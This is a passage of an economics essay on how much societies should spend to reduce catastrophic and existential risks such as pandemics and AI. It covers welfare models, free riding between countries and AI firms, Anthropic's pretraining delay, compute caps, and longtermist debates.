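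The inputs are too rough to justify that precision, and Martin and Pindyck call them speculative and largely illustrative. They found no estimates of what it would cost to prevent a major pandemic, so the 2% is a guess. For nuclear terrorism, they averaged a forecast of a 50% chance within ten years with others of about 5%. If they had used only the 5% figure, averting nuclear terrorism would fail even the ordinary test at both values of η. The flood, storm and earthquake frequencies are averages for a single country, whereas the pandemic is a worldwide event. The costs of averting pandemics and bioterrorism both include the capacity to produce vaccines quickly, which a society would need to build only once. The list omits nuclear war and asteroid impacts, which Martin and Pindyck consider much less likely, and does not include AI.

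### Counting deaths as well as lost consumption

The seven-catastrophe illustration converts pandemic deaths into lost consumption with a rough multiple of five. In *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck build deaths into the model, using a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption. Suppose a pandemic kills 5% of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza. The welfare loss is 7 × 5%, or 0.35 in units where each person consumes 1. At η = 2, a fall of *x* in everyone's consumption does the same harm if

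1/(1 − *x*) − 1 = 0.35

This gives *x* = 26%. At η = 4 the equivalent fall is 21%.

Martin and Pindyck's main estimates use η = 3 and a discount rate of 5%. In the milder scenario, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of people. Economic contractions, which they calibrate to historical falls in GDP, occur every 13 years and lower consumption by 12% on average. Society would give up about 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate pandemics. In a harsher scenario, where pandemics are twice as frequent and contractions are smaller but more frequent, it would give up 18%.

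Background risk accounts for about a third of both figures. Without the threat of economic contractions, society would pay about 6% of consumption to eliminate pandemics in the milder scenario and 11% in the harsher one. As in the earlier paper, the amounts can't simply be added together. In the milder scenario, society would pay about 23% of consumption to eliminate contractions and 10% to eliminate pandemics, but less than 29% to eliminate both. The scoring rule no longer holds, because a deadly catastrophe divides people into the living and the dead, who have different levels of welfare, so society has to compare the total welfare from each combination of policies directly.

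These figures depend heavily on the VSL. Lowering it to two or three times lifetime consumption reduces willingness to pay to between 4% and 9%. Even that came to at least $500 billion a year for the United States in 2018, when the entire Centers for Disease Control and Prevention budget was about $8 billion. This suggests that the country spent too little on pandemics, but it does not show how much more the country should have spent, because real programmes would reduce the risk rather than eliminate it.

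### Extending the method to extinction

With η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. An event that reduced everyone's consumption to zero would therefore be infinitely bad, and society would give up almost everything to avoid the slightest chance of it. This result does not arise in the 2015 model because, by assumption, every catastrophe leaves survivors with some consumption and extreme losses are rare enough to keep expected welfare finite. In the seven-catastrophe illustration, the average loss from each type must be below 1/η, which is 50% at η = 2 and 25% at η = 4. The limit is stricter when society faces several catastrophes at once. With the seven in the table, expected welfare becomes infinitely negative once η exceeds about 4.3, which is within the usual range of 2 to 5.

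The version with deaths gives a finite loss even if the whole population dies, equivalent to an 87.5% fall in consumption for η = 2. That number means little, because Martin and Pindyck interpret the welfare that remains after a death as the value of the dead person's wealth to heirs and other survivors, and extinction leaves no survivors.

The economist Philip Trammell raised a broader objection in *2-week summer course in "economic theory and global prioritization"*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (trammell, 2021). He wrote that the method relies on "a mathematical trick" that works only for proportional losses of consumption. About half a dozen economics students, including Trammell, had tried to extend the method to existential risk and given up.

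Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) explain in *Existential Risk and Growth* why richer societies should spend a larger share of income on survival, an effect that such models leave out. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, but staying alive does not. By contrast, a rich society and a poor one would give up the same share of consumption to avoid a 10% loss of consumption. With Jones's value of life and η = 2, a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, but it would be worth 13 if consumption doubled. Martin and Pindyck rule this out by fixing the VSL at seven times lifetime consumption, however rich people are. The evidence fits neither assumption well, since studies that Martin and Pindyck cite find that the VSL rises by only 5% or 6% when income rises by 10%.

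An early draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) also criticised the assumption that society faces a fixed list of catastrophes and can avert each one with a constant tax. Spending a constant share of output keeps the risk constant only if the size of the economy doesn't affect the danger. If growth brings more hazardous biotechnology and more powerful AI, a tax that is high enough today will be too low later. If growth improves safety faster than it adds danger, the tax could fall.

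Extinction can also reverse the effect of background risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, point out that having children can partly make up for people's own mortality, but not for the end of the species. The yearly risk of extinction therefore acts like an addition to the discount rate. They conclude that people who recognise a greater risk of extinction will have less incentive to prevent it, unless they believe a particular measure will work.

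That conclusion depends on what the measure does. Suppose other reasons for discounting add up to 2% a year. Removing 0.1 percentage points of yearly extinction risk is worth 2.2 years of present welfare if the total risk is 0.2%, but only 0.6 years if it is 2%. Halving the total risk is worth 2.2 years if it starts at 0.2% and 8.3 years if it starts at 2%. A higher total risk can therefore strengthen the case for a measure that removes a large share of it.

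Large projects against extinction still have to be judged together, but the ordinary test can now lead society to do too little. Suppose two separate dangers each carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and other discounting is again 2%. The future is worth 1/(2% + 1% + 1%), or 25 years of present welfare. It would be worth 33.3 years without one of the dangers and 50 without both. If eliminating each danger reduces every year's welfare by 28%, eliminating one leaves 0.72 × 33.3 = 24 years, which is less than the 25 from doing nothing. Eliminating both leaves 0.72 × 0.72 × 50 = 25.9 years, which is more. Society should therefore carry out both projects, even though each fails the ordinary test on its own.

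## Who benefits and who pays: other countries, competing firms and later generations

The calculations so far assume a single decision-maker who pays the whole cost of mitigation and counts every life it saves. Real governments pay from their own budgets, but most of the people they protect live in other countries or have not been born yet.

### Free riding between countries

Mitigation is a public good, so a country that pays for it receives only part of the benefit. Jones does not model several countries, but his baseline equation extends to them as an illustration. Suppose the world consists of *n* countries of equal size and wealth. The risk depends on their total spending, and a dollar is equally effective wherever it comes from. Each government counts only its own people's lives and takes the other governments' spending as given. A dollar then buys the same reduction in risk as before,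 but the government that spends it counts only 1/*n* of the lives saved. The condition for each country's best spending becomes

exp(6.93*s*) = (4.23/*n*)(1 − *s*)²

| Number of equal countries | Share of GDP each spends per year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 0.88% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.98% |
| 5 or more | 0 | 1% |

Five countries would all be better off if each spent 15.8%, but none of them would gain by starting alone. The spending figures in the table are based on the cost over all ten years. They are for a risk of 10%, because at 1% even a single decision-maker would spend nothing.

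When countries' economies differ in size, the largest spends the most. If one country produced half of world output and many small countries produced the rest, the large one would spend about 13% of its income and the small ones would spend nothing. A country with less than about 24% of world output would spend nothing, regardless of what the others did.

Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would cost $1 trillion and lower the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the United States would gain $646 billion from it, which is too little to justify paying for it alone. The measure would still be worth the money to a group of countries that shared the cost. Shulman and Thornley think that moving from fossil fuels to renewable energy is a real case like this.

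### What governments spend now

Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year. They base this on Toby Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million worldwide in 2020, so it probably misses much of the safety work AI companies have taken on since. Jones recommends spending 1% of GDP, which according to Gilson would be more than $310 billion a year for the United States alone. That is over 3,000 times Shulman and Thornley's figure. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, also says current funding is more than 1,000 times too low.

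Those ratios shrink under less generous assumptions. If spending has grown to $1 billion a year, and the target is the $55 billion a year that Jones's quick estimate implies when the cost is spread over a decade, spending would still be 55 times too low. Safety researchers might not be able to make good use of 55 times the money next year, however.

The gap is smaller for pandemics. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, though Shulman and Thornley consider much of that spending ill-suited to the most extreme threats. A 2022 pandemic law added only about $2 billion, and Congress dropped another $2.7 billion from a larger bill. The pandemic measures Shulman and Thornley propose would cost about ten times the 2019 budget. Martin and Pindyck's lowest estimate of what Americans would pay to eliminate pandemics is $500 billion a year.

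Free riding between countries cannot fully explain underspending on these risks, because the benefits of Shulman and Thornley's programme exceed its costs even when only American lives are counted. They also point to free riding within the country. Someone who campaigns for a safer world bears much of the cost but receives a tiny part of the benefit, and politicians win few votes by preventing a disaster that most people have never thought about.

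### One company slowing down alone

The problem is worse for AI companies, because one that slows down may also lose its market to a less careful competitor. Jones described this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that its rivals will continue regardless, and that it may be safer than they are.

RogerDearnaley puts rough numbers on this reasoning in a comment on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when the careful company develops it quickly, and only 60% when a rival does, then the careful company makes a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. But every company can believe it is the careful one. Shulman and Thornley add that the developer most likely to release a dangerous system is the one that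 most underestimates the danger.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently took on some of this burden alone. Its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

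Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Much less than six weeks of progress is lost because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

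The delay could have value even if the postponement is short. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Better security could lower the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day. Nobody has estimated that benefit. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might just fit the company's normal schedule.

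Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects this to postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company continues the practice throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model too, so their result is not independent support.

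Amodei believes that a careful company can also change how its rivals behave. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In this "Race to the Top", one company's spending on safety would give others a reason to spend more, the reverse of free riding. His evidence is his own account of recruitment, and it applies better to inexpensive practices that attract staff than to long delays that give up a commercial lead. He still wants legislation that binds every frontier company.

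### Taxes, caps and treaties

Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, and using the revenue for safety research. The tax would make companies pay for some of the risk they impose on everyone else, and it would fund research whose benefits no single company can keep for itself. But a flat tax on chips would make safety work more expensive along with every other use of them, and a country that imposed it alone might push data centres abroad.

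A cap can target the dangerous activity more directly. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the disclosures. They would also cap the share used to develop stronger models at 15%, which would free computing power for customers and safety research. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. That is far longer than the two or three days from Anthropic's pause, but they think it is still probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. The disclosures would also show how much companies really spend on safety.

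National rules stop careful companies from losing ground to domestic rivals, but they don't prevent free riding between countries. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress. Jones told Gilson that agreements and institutions like those for nuclear weapons might work, but that AI could be harder to contain because many more people may have access to it. Amodei rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably also require an international agreement.

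### How much weight voters give the future

Longtermists, who give great weight to how humanity's distant future goes, often count the interests of all the generations that could live. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government which did the same would have to demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office.

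They also argue that such a government would reduce existential risk only slightly more than one that followed ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best measures already pass the ordinary test, and each one reduces the benefit of adding another. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading widely and then a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. An early-warning system that halves the chance of catastrophe after a spread would also reduce it by 0.5 points on its own, but by only 0.25 if safer research is already in place.

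Jones's results partly support this. In the baseline, counting one later generation nearly doubles spending but lowers the remaining risk only from 0.67% to 0.56%. But when the cost is counted for all ten years, counting the later generation raises spending from zero to 4.9% of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.86%. Concern for later generations therefore adds little only if the interests of people alive today already justify the most productive measures.

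Shulman and Thornley make an exception for refuges, which would save few people now but could let survivors rebuild. They want governments to fund refuges up to the amount that citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future people. If that were $5 per American per year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year. Attitudes may be open to change. In one survey they cite, 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, but 50% did when asked to consider the long-term consequences. However, people who give that answer in a survey may still be unwilling to pay a tax.

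Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to cost-benefit analysis in politics and to seek extra money only by persuading citizens to care more about the future. Longtermists could instead treat cost-benefit analysis as a first step, arguing privately for more spending now and lobbying for it once governments have funded everything that passes the test. Shulman and Thornley reject both the private argument and the later lobbying. Their advice is sensible about what a democracy can sustain, but it doesn't settle how much future lives are worth.

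### Two challenges to the longtermist case

Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, questions whether reducing extinction risk now is as valuable as longtermists believe. In his simplest model, every century of human life is worth *v* and carries the same extinction risk *r*. Anyone who survives this century can expect a total of *v*/*r*, counting this century. An action that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of reaching that point by *f* × *r*, so its value is

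*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%. But a reduction of 0.1 percentage points is worth 50 years when the risk is 0.2% and only six months when it is 20%. People who think extinction is likely every century should put a lower value on the same absolute reduction, because on their view humanity will probably not survive long enough to benefit from it.

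The future is far more valuable if the danger is temporary. The table applies Thorstad's formulas to a risk that starts at 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%.

| How long the 20% risk lasts | Value of removing a tenth of this century's risk |
|---|---|
| Forever | 0.1 centuries |
| Ten centuries | 2.8 centuries |
| Five centuries | 8.3 centuries |
| One century | 20 centuries |

Thorstad accepts that such a "time of perils" would save the longtermist case, but he finds little evidence that risk will fall that much. His argument does not affect estimates like Jones's baseline, because they count only people already alive.

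Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, ask whether extinction is really the only disaster with permanent effects. They imagine governments that already divide money among risks so that an extra dollar saves equally many present lives everywhere. A donor who cares about all generations should then compare

percentage of all present and future lives lost / percentage of present lives lost

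For extinction, this ratio is 1. If humanity recovers fully after a disaster that kills 10% of people, the ratio is close to zero, so preventing extinction is the better use of money. If every later generation is also 10% smaller, the ratio is 1 and the donor does equally well by preventing either disaster.

Whether a population recovers from a disaster depends on how people decide the number of children to have. In a Malthusian model, where natural resources limit the population, it returns to its old level, though permanently increasing the supply of resources could still raise it forever. If social norms determine family size, nothing pushes the population to recover. In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic account of fertility, a disaster that destroys people and capital in equal proportion leaves wages and wealth per person unchanged, so families choose as many children as before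 and the loss is permanent.

The result holds only if those fertility patterns last for a very long time and governments have already balanced their spending. Alexandrie and Eden advise considerable caution about their estimates. If governments spend too little on extinction risks even when only present lives count, as Shulman and Thornley believe, an extra dollar may still do more good there.

### Whether growth makes the future safer

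Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect a time of perils. They first assume that the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The chance of surviving forever is exp(−*R*), where *R* is the sum of the yearly risks over all time. Faster growth shortens the time society spends at each level. If society spends 100 years at levels with a 0.2% yearly risk, the chance of catastrophe in that period is 18%, but doubling the speed of growth halves the time and lowers the chance to 10%. Stopping at a dangerous level is the worst choice, because any constant risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

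They then let a planner choose how much consumption to give up for safety. Let *A* be the level of technology and *z* the share of possible consumption that society actually takes. Consumption is *A* × *z*, and

yearly risk = constant × *A*^α × *z*^β

Here α measures how much technology adds to the danger, and β, which is larger, measures how strongly restraint reduces it. A poor society takes everything it can (*z* = 1), and the risk rises as technology advances. As society gets richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner lowers *z*. Solving the planner's problem for a rich society, with utility as in Jones's model, gives a yearly risk proportional to

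*A*^(−(β − α)(η − 1)/(β + η − 1))

With α = 1, β = 2 and η = 2, the exponent is −1/3. Each doubling of technology then raises consumption by 26% and lowers the yearly risk by 21%. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. This happens even if the planner cares little about the distant future, but only if η is above 1. At η = 1, the risk falls too slowly for humanity to have any chance of surviving forever.

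*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that faster growth may make each year more dangerous for a while, but society spends fewer years in danger. Suppose the yearly risk has just begun to fall from 0.2%. If technology grows at 2% a year, the risk falls by about 0.67% a year, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 26%. At 4% growth, that chance is 14%.

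Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster growth can also raise total risk if dangerous technologies advance faster while safety measures improve at their old pace. The effect also depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If developing each new technology carries a one-time risk, faster invention only brings the same risks forward, and stopping could be safer. In an early draft, they also found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger rises steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is usually above zero and may well be high. Up to that rate, society does not have to choose between consumption and survival.

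According to a forum *Summary* of his paper, Thorstad objected that the early draft tied danger to consumption, whereas the most worrying risks probably come from technology. The formula above meets much of this objection by including technology itself as a source of danger. But it still assumes that the planner can increase safety by giving up consumption, which may not be true for every technology.

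A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum post about the draft, quotes a more serious criticism from Carl Shulman. The model treats safety policy as a single decision by the whole world, but rivalry can create danger however rich countries become. Even without rivalry, free riding greatly increases the risk in this model. If ten equal countries each considered only their own people, the yearly risk in the example with 2% growth would be about 4.6 times as high at every level of technology. It would still fall as the countries got richer, but the chance of an eventual catastrophe would be about 75% instead of 26%.
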